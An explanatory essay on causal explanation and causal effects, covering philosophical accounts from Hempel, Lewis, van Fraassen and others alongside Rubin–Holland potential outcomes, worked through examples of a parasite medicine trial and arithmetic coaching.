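# Causal explanation and causal effects: does explaining a system require knowing its internal mechanism?

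## What is being asked: effects, causes and mechanisms

A causal effect is the difference that an input makes to an output, such as the amount that a fertiliser adds to a harvest. A causal explanation answers a "why" or "how" question by giving information about causes. Philosophers, statisticians and working scientists disagree about whether measuring an effect is already a way of explaining. Someone who has measured an effect well can predict how the output will change when the input changes, but it is less clear that they can explain the output without also finding the parts and steps that connect the input to it.

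The disagreement comes from two views of causation, which Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*. On the mechanistic view, a physical process or mechanism connects the cause to its effect. On the difference-making view, the effect would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without the cause, so anyone who controls the cause has some control over the effect. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues suspect that scientists who make causal claims often have the mechanistic view in mind, while the statistical methods that support those claims usually test for difference-making.

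### One medicine, three questions

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives a simple example. Researchers run a trial in which they randomly choose which schoolchildren get a medicine. One third of the children are healthy without it and two thirds with it. Ann took the medicine and is healthy.

The trial was designed to measure the medicine's average effect on health, which was an increase of one third. Each child is a unit, the thing a cause acts on (in other studies the unit might be a machine, or one run of a program on one input). Each child has what statisticians call potential outcomes, the outcome she would have with the medicine and the outcome she would have without it. The medicine's causal effect on her is the difference between the two, and the average causal effect is the mean of these differences over all the children. A health ministry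 deciding whether to buy the medicine needs this number and may not need much else.

Ann's parents might ask whether she is healthy because of the medicine. If she had fallen ill, a court might ask whether the medicine was the cause. The trial doesn't answer either question, however many children took part, because a medicine that helps a few children and has no effect on the rest could produce the same share of healthy children as one that helps many and harms some. In 1843 John Stuart Mill distinguished the study of the effects of causes from the study of the causes of effects, and he thought the effects of causes "far more accessible to our study". Statisticians have mostly ignored his warning, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013).

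An average effect can be zero even when the effect in a single case is large. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example from an earlier textbook. A gambler will win $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, guesses heads, and loses. On average, guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference to winnings. But this coin landed on tails, so guessing tails would have won the gambler $10,000.

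A pharmacologist asks how the medicine works in the body, and the trial doesn't show this either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses nearly the same case to show that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing the drug's mechanism of action. Conversely, a chemist may know exactly what a compound does to a parasite in a dish without knowing how many children would benefit from taking it.

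### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

In everyday terms, a cause is something whose presence or amount makes a difference to something else, its effect. Many scientists and statisticians go further and treat a cause as something that can be changed in order to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys this view, which separates causes from mere signs. A barometer's reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm.

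The push must be an intervention, which is a change that sets one variable from outside and affects the outcome only through that variable. The encyclopedia calls such a change "surgical". Suppose an experimenter gives children a pill that has no effect itself, and they recover faster because being treated cheers them up. The experimenter has changed who swallows the pill, and recovery has changed too, but swallowing the pill did not cause the recovery. Researchers give a dummy pill to the children who don't get the medicine so that both groups have the same expectations and any remaining difference has to come from the drug. The definition doesn't require that people be able to make the change, so the moon's pull counts as a cause of the tides even though nobody can adjust the moon.

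A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "If Ann had not taken the medicine, she would be ill." The answer to the question about Ann depends on whether this statement is true, but nobody can observe this directly because she did take the medicine.

### Reading structural equations

Structural equations are a compact way of writing down which things depend on which. There is one equation per variable, and it states how the variable's direct causes produce it. Dawid and colleagues leave open what the medicine treats, so suppose that it kills an intestinal parasite and that children take it when the school nurse advises them to. Every variable below is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

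- Taken = Advised
- Parasite = Caught × (1 − Taken)
- Healthy = (1 − Parasite) × (1 − Other illness)

Each equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right. Multiplying works like "and", since a product of ones and zeros is 1 only when every factor is 1. So a child still has the parasite at the end of term if she caught it and did not take the medicine, and she is healthy if she has neither the parasite nor some other illness. Three variables (Advised, Caught and Other illness) have no equation, because their values come from outside the model. Anything else that matters, such as the medicine being fresh, stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has similar equations for a gas grill, which hold only while there is enough oxygen for a flame.

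The equals sign is misleading because the order matters here, whereas in algebra "Taken = Advised" and "Advised = Taken" mean the same thing. Changing the nurse's advice changes what the child takes, but secretly giving a child the medicine doesn't change the advice.

We represent an intervention on a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. To represent withholding the medicine from Ann, we replace "Taken = Advised" with "Taken = 0" and recalculate the other variables. The result depends on whether Ann had caught the parasite, which the trial never recorded.

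| | Ann had caught it: as it happened | Ann had caught it: Taken set to 0 | Ann had not caught it: as it happened | Ann had not caught it: Taken set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Caught | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other illness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parasite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both "as it happened" columns, the nurse advised Ann, Ann took the medicine and she is healthy, so an observer who knew only this could not tell the two cases apart. Without the medicine, she would be ill if she had caught the parasite and healthy if she had not. The top row never changes, because an intervention alters only what is downstream of it. For the same reason, supposing that Ann went without the medicine does not imply that the nurse kept quiet.

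The same three equations reproduce the trial if one third of the children have neither the parasite nor another illness, one third have only the parasite, and one third have both. If Taken is set to 0 for everyone, only the first group is healthy. If it is set to 1, the parasite-only group is healthy too, for a total of two thirds. Other equations would give the same totals, so the trial does not show that these are the right ones.

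Observing who takes the medicine differs from setting who takes it. Suppose the nurse advises exactly those children who have caught the parasite to take the medicine. Then every child who doesn't take it is healthy, but only half of those who take it end up healthy, because the other half have a second illness that it can't treat. Someone who only compared the two groups would conclude that a useful medicine does harm. An intervention removes the equation that makes taking the medicine depend on the nurse's choice.

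All this assumes that the remaining equations stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy, and they warn that real systems can violate it, because giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. If treated children stopped washing their hands, the old equation for health might no longer hold.

### Mediators and mechanisms

In the equations the parasite stands between the medicine and health. A variable in that position, causally between an input and an output, is a mediator. Whether a model contains one is partly up to the person who writes it. Put the second equation inside the third and the parasite's state at the end of term disappears:

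- Healthy = (1 − Caught × (1 − Taken)) × (1 − Other illness)

Every prediction about health when Taken is 0 or 1 is the same as before, but the medicine now counts as a direct cause of health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, whether a cause is "direct" always depends on which variables the model includes, and such models presuppose a broadly difference-making notion of cause. Structural equations can include any number of intermediate steps, and each step will still be a statement about what depends on what.

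A mechanism is the parts of a system, what they do, and the organisation by which they produce its behaviour. Philosophers have offered many definitions since the 1990s. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. Later authors dropped the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports broad agreement that a mechanism consists, at minimum, of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for the phenomenon. On any of these definitions a mechanism does something, so neither a heap of parts nor a correlation counts as one.

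The medicine's mechanism might be that the drug dissolves in the gut, reaches the worm and binds to its nerve cells. The worm's muscles then stop working, it loses its grip, and the gut carries it out. Knowing that the mediator is the removal of the parasite is only a start, because a pharmacologist would still want to know how the drug removes it. Descriptions of mechanisms also usually include where the parts are and the order and speed at which they act, which a diagram of variables and arrows leaves out.

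### Events, regularities and capacities

People who disagree about whether something is an explanation are sometimes trying to explain different things. One person may want to explain why Ann is healthy this term, which is a single event. Another may want to explain why children who get the medicine are healthy more often, which is a regularity. A third may want to explain why the medicine can kill the parasite, which is a capacity. A capacity is a fact about what the medicine would do in the right circumstances, so even a tablet that nobody ever swallows has it.

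Cummins's *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* summarises an older model of explanation, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this model, scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and starting conditions, and explain a law by deriving it from deeper laws, as the law of the pendulum is derived from Newton's laws of motion. Few philosophers defend the model now. Cummins's title contrasts the model's question about laws with the question of how a system works.

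Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, uses a drinking glass to show how easily people confuse an event with a capacity. To explain why the glass broke, one cites an event, such as somebody hitting it. To explain how it became fragile, one describes how it was made. To explain what makes it fragile, one describes its present molecules and the bonds between them, without citing any earlier event. "Why is the glass fragile?" could be asking for either of the last two explanations, and a true answer to the wrong question is useless. Ylikoski complains that philosophers who speak of explaining a system's "behaviour" invite the same confusion, since the word covers both what a system did and what it can do. Capacities also depend on surroundings that people rarely specify. For example, people don't call an iron bar fragile, although a cold enough one will probably break under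 a hammer.

A regularity can be part of an explanation or the thing that needs explaining. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate this with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If a balloon pops while its owner is heating it with a hairdryer, the law helps to explain why it popped. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when they get hotter, because it only restates that fact in symbols. Similarly, the trial's result may help to explain why Ann recovered, but it doesn't explain why the medicine makes recovery more likely.

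On the difference-making account, explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on and how it would change if those things changed. In the best-known version, by the philosopher James Woodward, a relationship that holds under interventions is already explanatory, because it can be used to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. On the mechanistic account, explaining a behaviour means describing the mechanism that produces it. Wesley Salmon held a strict version of this view and denied that the gas law explains even the popping of the balloon, because it leaves out the molecules that cause it. Siegel and Craver, who also defend mechanistic explanation, think that whether a mechanism is needed depends on what is being explained. A cause and a reliable regularity can be enough to explain an event, but explaining why the regularity holds requires some information about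 the inner workings.

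## Why citing a cause explains and citing an effect usually does not

The difference-making and mechanistic accounts are both based on the assumption that explaining something means saying something about its causes. Carl Hempel, who did most to develop the older, law-based model, tried to define explanation without relying on the notion of a cause because he thought that notion needed clarifying first. Philosophers now put causes at the centre largely because of the counterexamples to his definition.

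### Explanation as derivation

Hempel's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means "lawful") treats an explanation as an argument from laws and starting conditions to whatever needs explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law without which the conclusion would not follow.

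The model fits a lot of textbook science. Van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), gives the example of two kilograms of copper at 60°C dropped into three kilograms of water at 20°C. Both settle at 22.5°C. To explain this figure, a physicist notes that a kilogram of copper gives up only a tenth as much heat per degree as a kilogram of water, and that energy is conserved, so the heat the copper loses equals the heat the water gains. If T is the final temperature, then:

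0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

The only solution is T = 22.5. Conservation of energy is the law, and the masses and starting temperatures are among the conditions.

Hempel thought such an argument explains because it shows that the phenomenon "was to be expected". Anyone who knew the premises in advance could have predicted 22.5°C. The premises must include a law, because an accidental generalisation does not explain its instances. If every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 happened to be bald, that would not explain why any one of them was. Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law, but the worst problem for his model arises even when everyone agrees on the laws.

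### Running the derivation backwards

A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. On flat ground, the pole, the shadow and a ray of sunlight form a right-angled triangle, so the pole's height divided by the shadow's length is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. The tangent here is 100 ÷ 75, or about 1.333, so the angle is about 53.1°. Any two of the height, the shadow's length and the angle are enough to calculate the third.

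| Given | Derived | Does the derivation explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Height 100 ft, angle 53.1° | Shadow = 100 ÷ 1.333 = 75 ft | Yes |
| Shadow 75 ft, angle 53.1° | Height = 75 × 1.333 = 100 ft | No |
| Height 100 ft, shadow 75 ft | Angle with tangent 1.333 = 53.1° | No |

All three derivations meet Hempel's requirements, and all three use the law that light travels in straight lines. But the pole isn't 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long, and the sun isn't where it is because of the pole's height or the shadow's length. At most, as van Fraassen points out, the shadow explains how somebody came to know the pole's height.

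The copper example has the same problem. We can use the equation just as easily to calculate the copper's initial temperature of 60°C from the final temperature of 22.5°C, but the final temperature doesn't explain why the copper was hot.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a barometer falls exactly when a storm is coming. Its fall is then an excellent reason to expect the storm, but doesn't explain it. Falling air pressure causes both, so citing another effect of the same cause also fails to explain. Wesley Salmon added a case where the premise is irrelevant: John Jones regularly takes birth-control pills, no man who takes them gets pregnant, and therefore Jones doesn't get pregnant.

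The model also rules out good explanations. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never do. A doctor can still explain a patient's paresis by citing his untreated syphilis, even though nobody could reasonably have expected him to develop it.

So good grounds for expecting something are neither enough to explain it nor always necessary. Salmon thought that the explanations that work cite causes. In his history of the debate, *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, he noted that Hempel described explanation in two ways in the same 1965 essay. Near the beginning, Hempel says that an explanation shows that something was to be expected, and at the end he says that it shows how something fits into a "nomic nexus", or network of laws. Salmon preferred to speak of a causal nexus, and he went on to develop his own theory of causal processes.

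### Lewis on causal histories

David Lewis proposed in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". An event's causal history contains the event itself, whatever it depends on, whatever those things depend on, and so on. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. It also includes the birth of the driver's grandmother, although hardly anyone would mention that when explaining the crash.

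Lewis's account handles the flagpole case because the pole's height is part of the shadow's causal history, but the shadow is not part of the pole's. Similarly, the barometer's fall isn't part of the storm's causal history, whereas the drop in air pressure is part of the history of both. Lewis did not object to derivations from laws as such. He thought they explain when they give information about causes, and that this is why the good ones look explanatory.

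Every explanation is partial, because nobody could recite a whole causal history. Hempel had compared a statement that names a cause but leaves the laws indefinite to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that explanatory information is more like treasure that a shipwreck has scattered across the sea floor, where each coin is worth having even though nobody will ever find them all. He also thought Hempel's standard was unfair to our ancestors, who may have got nearly all the laws wrong and still knew a lot about what caused what.

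Naming a cause is only one way to give information about a causal history. Someone might trace a chain of causes, or say only that the process involved negative feedback, without knowing its parts. The information can also be negative. If a CIA man was in the room when a foreign leader dropped dead, saying that his presence was a coincidence tells the listener that the causal history includes no plot. Lewis found a little information even in the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The explanation rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give a real sedative to everyone who takes it.

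According to Skow's *Causal explanation*, Lewis counts a statement as saying something about an event's causes if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis about what they were. This test is too generous. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" passes, since it rules out ghostly causes. Lewis's defenders can reply that the statement is true but too obvious to be worth making. That reply doesn't help with Skow's other example. Suppose radioactive decay has no cause. Then "this atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" passes the test and may well tell the listener something new, yet it sounds like a reason to think the decay has no explanation.

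The test may even count a barometer's fall as explaining the storm. If the barometer works, its fall rules out every history of the storm in which the air pressure stayed high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to a closely related theory by Peter Railton, on which a bare correlation would count as a partial explanation. Lewis therefore needs a way to separate describing a causal history from supplying evidence about it, which the test doesn't provide. Skow (2017) avoids the problem with a stricter theory. *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* argues that, with one kind of exception, the reasons why an event occurred are its causes. On that view, neither the missing ghosts nor the barometer's fall would count as a reason.

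### A tower built for its shadow

Which cause people mention depends on what they want to know. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which several people explain the same road death. The doctor cites a haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a defective brake, and the town planner some tall shrubbery at the bend. Lewis could accept all of these as parts of one causal history. But van Fraassen thought that context both picks out a cause and produces the asymmetry between pole and shadow, so a suitable context should reverse it.

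Bas van Fraassen wrote a short story, *The Tower and the Shadow*, in which an effect seems to explain its cause. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 in honour of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the Chevalier built the tower where he had killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, with every setting sun, and "that is why the tower had to be so high". If the housemaid is right, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower.

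In van Fraassen's story, the Chevalier's wish for a shadow explains the tower's height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. If he had miscalculated and the shadow never reached the terrace, his wish would still explain the height. Van Fraassen doesn't really disagree, since he describes the story as a shift from one sort of cause to another, "a person's desires". His example shows that "because of the shadow" can be a good answer, but not that an effect can explain its own cause.

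Philip Kitcher and Salmon also objected that van Fraassen's theory lets almost anything explain almost anything, because it lets context decide what is relevant. An astrologer, for example, could explain the date of John F. Kennedy's death by the positions of the planets. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, answer that this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context chooses only among the factors that accepted science counts as relevant, and astrology supplies none. This defence seems fair, but it makes his position less radical, because context no longer determines relevance alone. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also relies on more than context. It derives several features of explanation from the way conversations work, but only after assuming that "because"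 communicates a relation of dependence, typically a causal one.

### Hearts that exist because they pump

Biologists routinely seem to explain things by their effects. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries. It is natural to add that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, even though a heart must exist before it can pump.

Robert Cummins rejected this kind of explanation because, as *Functional Analysis and Etiology* reports, he thought that what the heart does is "causally irrelevant to its presence". Hempel's model doesn't support the explanation either. Deducing that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates requires the premise that only a heart can circulate blood, which is false because a mechanical pump can too.

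In 1973, Larry Wright proposed a way for a thing's effects to explain why it is there. According to *Functional explanation*, he held that a thing has the function of doing X if it is there because it does X, and if doing X is a consequence of its being there. Making a thumping noise is not a function of the heart, since animals don't have hearts because of the noise.

Ann has a heart because her ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to have children who inherited the tendency to grow hearts. Each cause in this chain comes before its effect, and the pumping of Ann's own heart today had no part in giving her a heart. The first half of Wright's definition therefore explains an effect by its cause, though it looks like the reverse. "Hearts exist because they pump blood" sounds circular only because it uses the same word for the ancestors' hearts and for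 Ann's.

Harvey could have meant this even though he wrote more than two centuries before Darwin. According to Lewis, someone who says that we have lungs because they keep us alive means that some process produced them which tends to produce life-sustaining organs. The speaker needn't know whether the process was evolution or creation. The statement still gives information about a causal history, though rather abstractly. Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation by purpose can be translated in this way, and Skow calls the simple version of the translation too simple.

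Cummins used functions differently. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes his account, on which a part's function is whatever causal role it plays within a larger system. Listing what the heart contributes therefore helps explain how blood circulates. It doesn't explain why there is a heart, and Cummins didn't claim that it did.

### Equilibrium explanations

Some explanations seem to cite neither causes nor effects. In *Equilibrium explanation*, Elliott Sober (1983) gives as an example Ronald Fisher's account of why a population has roughly equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a generation of 60 men and 40 women has 120 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the men average two children each and the women three. People who had daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren than people who had sons. If a tendency to have daughters is heritable, it will spread,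 and the surplus of men will shrink. When there are more women than men, people who had sons can expect more grandchildren, so the advantage disappears only at equal numbers. Sober notes in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* that Fisher had to assume that mating is random and that parents differ in their mix of sons and daughters.

Fisher's argument shows that the population's sex ratio would have ended up near 1:1 from almost any starting point, without using the actual ratio in any past year. Sober concluded that this isn't a causal explanation, because a causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it from there.

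Skow replies that Sober was looking for the wrong cause. The exact ratio in the year 1000 is too specific, since other ratios would have led to the same result. The cause is the less specific fact that the population was never all male or all female. Fisher's "if the ratio had been such and such" statements then explain why that fact matters. Skow makes the same distinction for a rock dropped from one metre that lands at 4.4 metres per second. The height of the drop is the reason for the speed, and the law relating speed to height is the reason why the height is a reason. People mention the law because they expect the listener to ask next why the height matters. Skow thinks Hempel's mistake was to treat laws as reasons for the event itself.

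This reply is ingenious, but it awkwardly leaves almost everything people admire in Fisher's argument out of the answer to his question. Lewis's looser thesis may do better, because under it Fisher's argument can count as abstract information about the kind of history the population had. Even this thesis may not cover every case. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many equilibrium explanations in biology are so idealised that they don't accurately represent the causes at all.

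If Sober and Rice are right, some explanations don't work by citing causes. That would be a problem for Lewis, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants to explain things by their effects. Fisher's explanation of the equal sex ratio, for example, doesn't appeal to any consequence of today's ratio.

One of the examples Lewis discusses comes closer to doing this. A beam of light enters a block of uneven glass at point A, passes through C and leaves at B. We might say that it passes through C because C lies on the quickest path from A to B, and light takes the quickest path. This sounds as if the beam's destination explains its route. Lewis doubted that the principle of the quickest path explains the route at all. If it does, he thought, that is because the listener already knows that light bends at each point according to the glass around that point. The listener can then infer something from the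 principle about the glass between A and C, which affected the beam before it reached C. The glass beyond C did not affect whether the beam got there.

### What a list of effects leaves out

A flagpole casts a shadow, attracts lightning and holds up a flag. No list of such effects, however long, explains why the pole is there or why it is 100 feet high. An effect helps explain these facts only through an earlier cause, such as the town council wanting a flag that sailors could see from the harbour.

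An estimate of a causal effect gives the size of one effect of a cause. The result of the medicine trial can help explain why the treated children did better, but it doesn't explain why Ann took the medicine. She took it in the trial because a random draw put her in the treated group. Outside the trial, she might have taken it because the school nurse advised it or because her parents had read an advertisement, and its effect on her health could be the same in each case.

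When researchers randomise who gets the medicine, they break the link between taking it and whatever normally leads a child to take it. Their estimate of the medicine's effect therefore can't show why children normally take it. The estimate would have been the same if children normally took the medicine on a doctor's orders or on a dare.

An estimate can still help explain how the cause came about. Suppose the nurse reads the trial's results and advises Ann to take the medicine because of them. The published figure is then one reason Ann took it. Like the Chevalier's wish, it works through what somebody believed or wanted beforehand. The nurse would have given the same advice if the figure had been a misprint, and Ann's later recovery played no part in that advice.

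## What a causal effect is and why it cannot be observed

The medicine trial measured an average, but statisticians define a causal effect for a single unit. Jerzy Neyman used the idea in the first half of the twentieth century to analyse field experiments, and Donald Rubin turned it into a general account of causal inference in the 1970s. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) set out a simplified version, which he called Rubin's model, and explained why nobody can observe the effect it defines.

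### Two scores for one pupil

Suppose a school gives some pupils a term of extra arithmetic coaching, and every pupil takes a ten-question test at the end of term. In Holland's notation, each pupil is a unit u, coaching is the treatment t, and ordinary lessons are the control c. A pupil's potential outcomes are Yt(u), the score she would get after coaching, and Yc(u), the score she would get after ordinary lessons. The causal effect of coaching on her is the difference, Yt(u) − Yc(u). If Ada would score 8 with coaching and 6 without it, the effect of coaching on her is +2.

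An effect is relative to an alternative. Coaching might add two marks compared with ordinary lessons and five compared with no lessons, so "the effect of coaching" is incomplete until somebody says what the pupil would have had instead. Holland found this idea missing from David Hume's analysis of causation, in which a cause is something that is always followed by its effect.

The notation also assumes no interference between units, meaning that Ada's score depends on whether she gets coaching and not on whether Ben does. If coached pupils help their friends with homework, Ada no longer has just two potential scores. In a class of 20, she could have more than a million, one for each of the 2²⁰ ways to hand out the coaching. The assumption is reasonable for pupils in different towns, but doubtful for a medicine against parasites, because a cured child stops infecting her classmates. Researchers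 can check it in part by coaching a few pupils in some schools and most pupils in others, then comparing the uncoached pupils in the two groups of schools. If pupils affect each other only within a school, researchers can treat the whole school as the unit. Statisticians usually combine this assumption with another, that everyone who gets the treatment gets the same version of it, and call the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

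### The fundamental problem

Ada spends the term either with coaching or without it. At the end we see either Yt(Ada) or Yc(Ada), never both, so we never see the difference between them. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A better test or a larger class wouldn't solve it, because the event that would have produced the missing score never happened.

Even when people seem to observe an effect directly, they are inferring it. Someone flicks a switch, the light comes on, and she concludes that flicking the switch turned it on. She saw only what happened after she flicked it, and she assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. She would be less sure of this if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

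Holland described two ways around the problem. His "scientific solution" is to find a substitute for the missing outcome. His "statistical solution" is to estimate an average effect instead of the individual one.

### Finding a stand-in for the missing outcome

The obvious substitute for a unit's unobserved outcome is the outcome of the same unit at another time. An engineer measures a machine's output under c, applies t, and measures again. The difference between the two measurements is the effect of t relative to c if two assumptions hold. Temporal stability means the machine would give the same result under c whenever she tried it. Causal transience means neither the earlier trial of c nor its measurement alters the later result under t.

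Both assumptions are plausible for light switches and a lot of laboratory equipment. The engineer can repeat the measurement under c several times, and go back to c after trying t, to see whether the reading returns to its earlier value. If the reading drifts, at least one assumption is false. If it doesn't, she still has to assume that it would not have drifted at the moment she applied t.

The assumptions clearly fail for Ada. After a term of ordinary lessons she is older and knows more arithmetic, so she would begin a second term, this time with coaching, in a different state. In their textbook, Guido Imbens and Rubin call it "a fundamental mistake" to treat one object at different times as the same unit. A statistician disagreed in the comments on a blog post, *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez SUTVA is mostly not necessary for valid causal estimation* (2026). He accepted that units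 change over time, but pointed out that generalising from one unit to another also requires assumptions.

Another stand-in is a second unit, if we assume unit homogeneity, which means that the two units would respond identically, so that Yt(u₁) = Yt(u₂) and Yc(u₁) = Yc(u₂). A metallurgist relies on this assumption when she cuts two samples from one steel bar, heats one and leaves the other alone. She can make it more plausible by preparing the samples carefully, and she can test other samples from the bar to see how much they vary. But samples that look identical may still differ in some way that matters. A computer program run twice from the same starting state seems to come close to satisfying all three assumptions, although whether they hold inside a neural network is a separate question.

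### Estimating an average instead

Pupils are neither stable nor interchangeable, so the school needs the statistical solution. Write E(Y) for the average of Y over all the pupils. Since an average of differences equals the difference of the averages, the average causal effect, T, is:

T = E(Yt − Yc) = E(Yt) − E(Yc)

Holland remarked that this "does not look like much", but it means that we can learn about the average score with coaching from some pupils and the average score without it from others, so no pupil has to be in both groups.

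The choice of pupils for each group matters a great deal. Suppose coaching would add exactly two marks to each of four pupils' scores. A kind teacher gives the coaching to the two weakest, Cleo and Dev.

| Pupil | Yt | Yc | Effect | Coached? | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 6 | +2 | No | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | +2 | No | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | +2 | Yes | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 0 | +2 | Yes | 2 |

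The coached pupils average 3 and the others average 5. The observed difference is −2, so the coaching looks harmful, as the medicine did when the nurse chose who took it.

Holland's equation 15 shows where the error comes from. Because the effect is the same for everyone, each pupil's Yt is her Yc plus T. Now write E(Yc | t) for the average of Yc among pupils who get coaching, and E(Yc | c) for its average among those who don't. The coached group's observed average is then T + E(Yc | t), and the other group's is E(Yc | c). Subtracting one from the other gives:

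Observed difference = T + {E(Yc | t) − E(Yc | c)}

The part in braces is how far apart the groups would have been if nobody had received coaching. Cleo and Dev would have averaged 1, and Ada and Ben 5, so it equals 1 − 5 = −4, and the observed difference is 2 − 4 = −2. If the pupils were all alike, as unit homogeneity requires, it would be zero whoever got the coaching, but a constant effect isn't enough to make it zero.

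### What randomisation changes

Suppose the teacher draws two of the four names from a hat. There are six possible draws, all equally likely.

| Coached pupils | Average with coaching | Average without | Observed difference | Part in braces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben | 7 | 1 | +6 | +4 |
| Ada, Cleo | 6 | 2 | +4 | +2 |
| Ada, Dev | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0 |
| Ben, Cleo | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0 |
| Ben, Dev | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
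| Cleo, Dev | 3 | 5 | −2 | −4 |

The observed difference is right in only two of the six draws, and one draw reproduces the kind teacher's mistake exactly. Across all six it averages +2, which is the true effect. Randomisation removes any tendency for one group to be stronger than the other. The groups can still differ by accident in any particular draw, but these differences shrink as the groups grow. With 4,000 pupils, a thousand like each of these four, about 95 draws in 100 would give a difference between 1.86 and 2.14.

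This relies on an assumption Holland calls independence, which is that the treatment a unit gets is statistically unrelated to its potential outcomes, so that E(Yc | t) and E(Yc | c) both equal E(Yc), and likewise for Yt. A properly conducted lottery makes this plausible. It is much less plausible when teachers, doctors or pupils choose the treatment, since their reasons are usually connected with the likely outcome. Researchers can check part of the assumption by comparing the groups on things they measured beforehand, such as last year's marks, but they can't compare the groups on Yc itself, because they never see it for anyone who got the coaching. Without a lottery, they often make the weaker assumption that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among pupils who had the same marks beforehand.

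### When the average applies to one pupil

An education official choosing a programme for a whole state can use T as it stands, but Ada's parents can use it only if they also assume a constant effect, meaning that coaching adds the same amount to every pupil's score. Under that assumption, if Ada scored 8 with coaching and T is 2, she would have scored 6 without it. Holland warned that if effects vary widely, T may be irrelevant to a particular unit, "no matter how carefully we estimate it!"

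The assumption is sometimes reasonable for carefully prepared materials but seldom for people. Researchers can test part of it by dividing the pupils into subgroups and estimating the average effect in each. If coaching adds five marks for weak readers and none for strong ones, the effect isn't constant. If it adds two in every subgroup, the effect may still vary among the pupils within each one, which people easily forget. The statistician in the blog comments complained of a "sleight of hand", also present in his own textbooks, where authors stress that data reveal only averages and then treat the average as if it held for each person.

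In 1935, Neyman and Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, quarrelled over which hypothesis to test when comparing treatments. Neyman wanted to test whether different treatments gave a field the same average yield. If they did, he thought it "uninteresting and academic" whether they affected individual plots. On Holland's reading, Fisher's hypothesis was that the treatment made no difference to any plot. If coaching raised the marks of half the pupils by two and lowered the rest by two, the average would stay the same, so Neyman's hypothesis would be true even though Fisher's was false. Fisher replied that his hypothesis might be foolish, but his test had been designed for it.

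### "No causation without manipulation"

The effect Yt(u) − Yc(u) is defined only if the same unit could have received either treatment. Holland and Rubin summed up this restriction in the motto "no causation without manipulation", meaning that something counts as a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. Smoking can count as a cause of harm because an experiment on it is possible in principle, even if it would be too expensive or too cruel to run. Holland doesn't count a person's race or sex as a cause, because he regards these as attributes and thinks that a unit with a different attribute would no longer be the same unit.

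He compares three explanations of a student's good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" fits the model, since the teacher might not have coached her. "Because she is a woman" means only, in his view, that women did better on the exam than men. "Because she studied" is a borderline case. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that would be something done to her, whereas the explanation is about something she chose to do.

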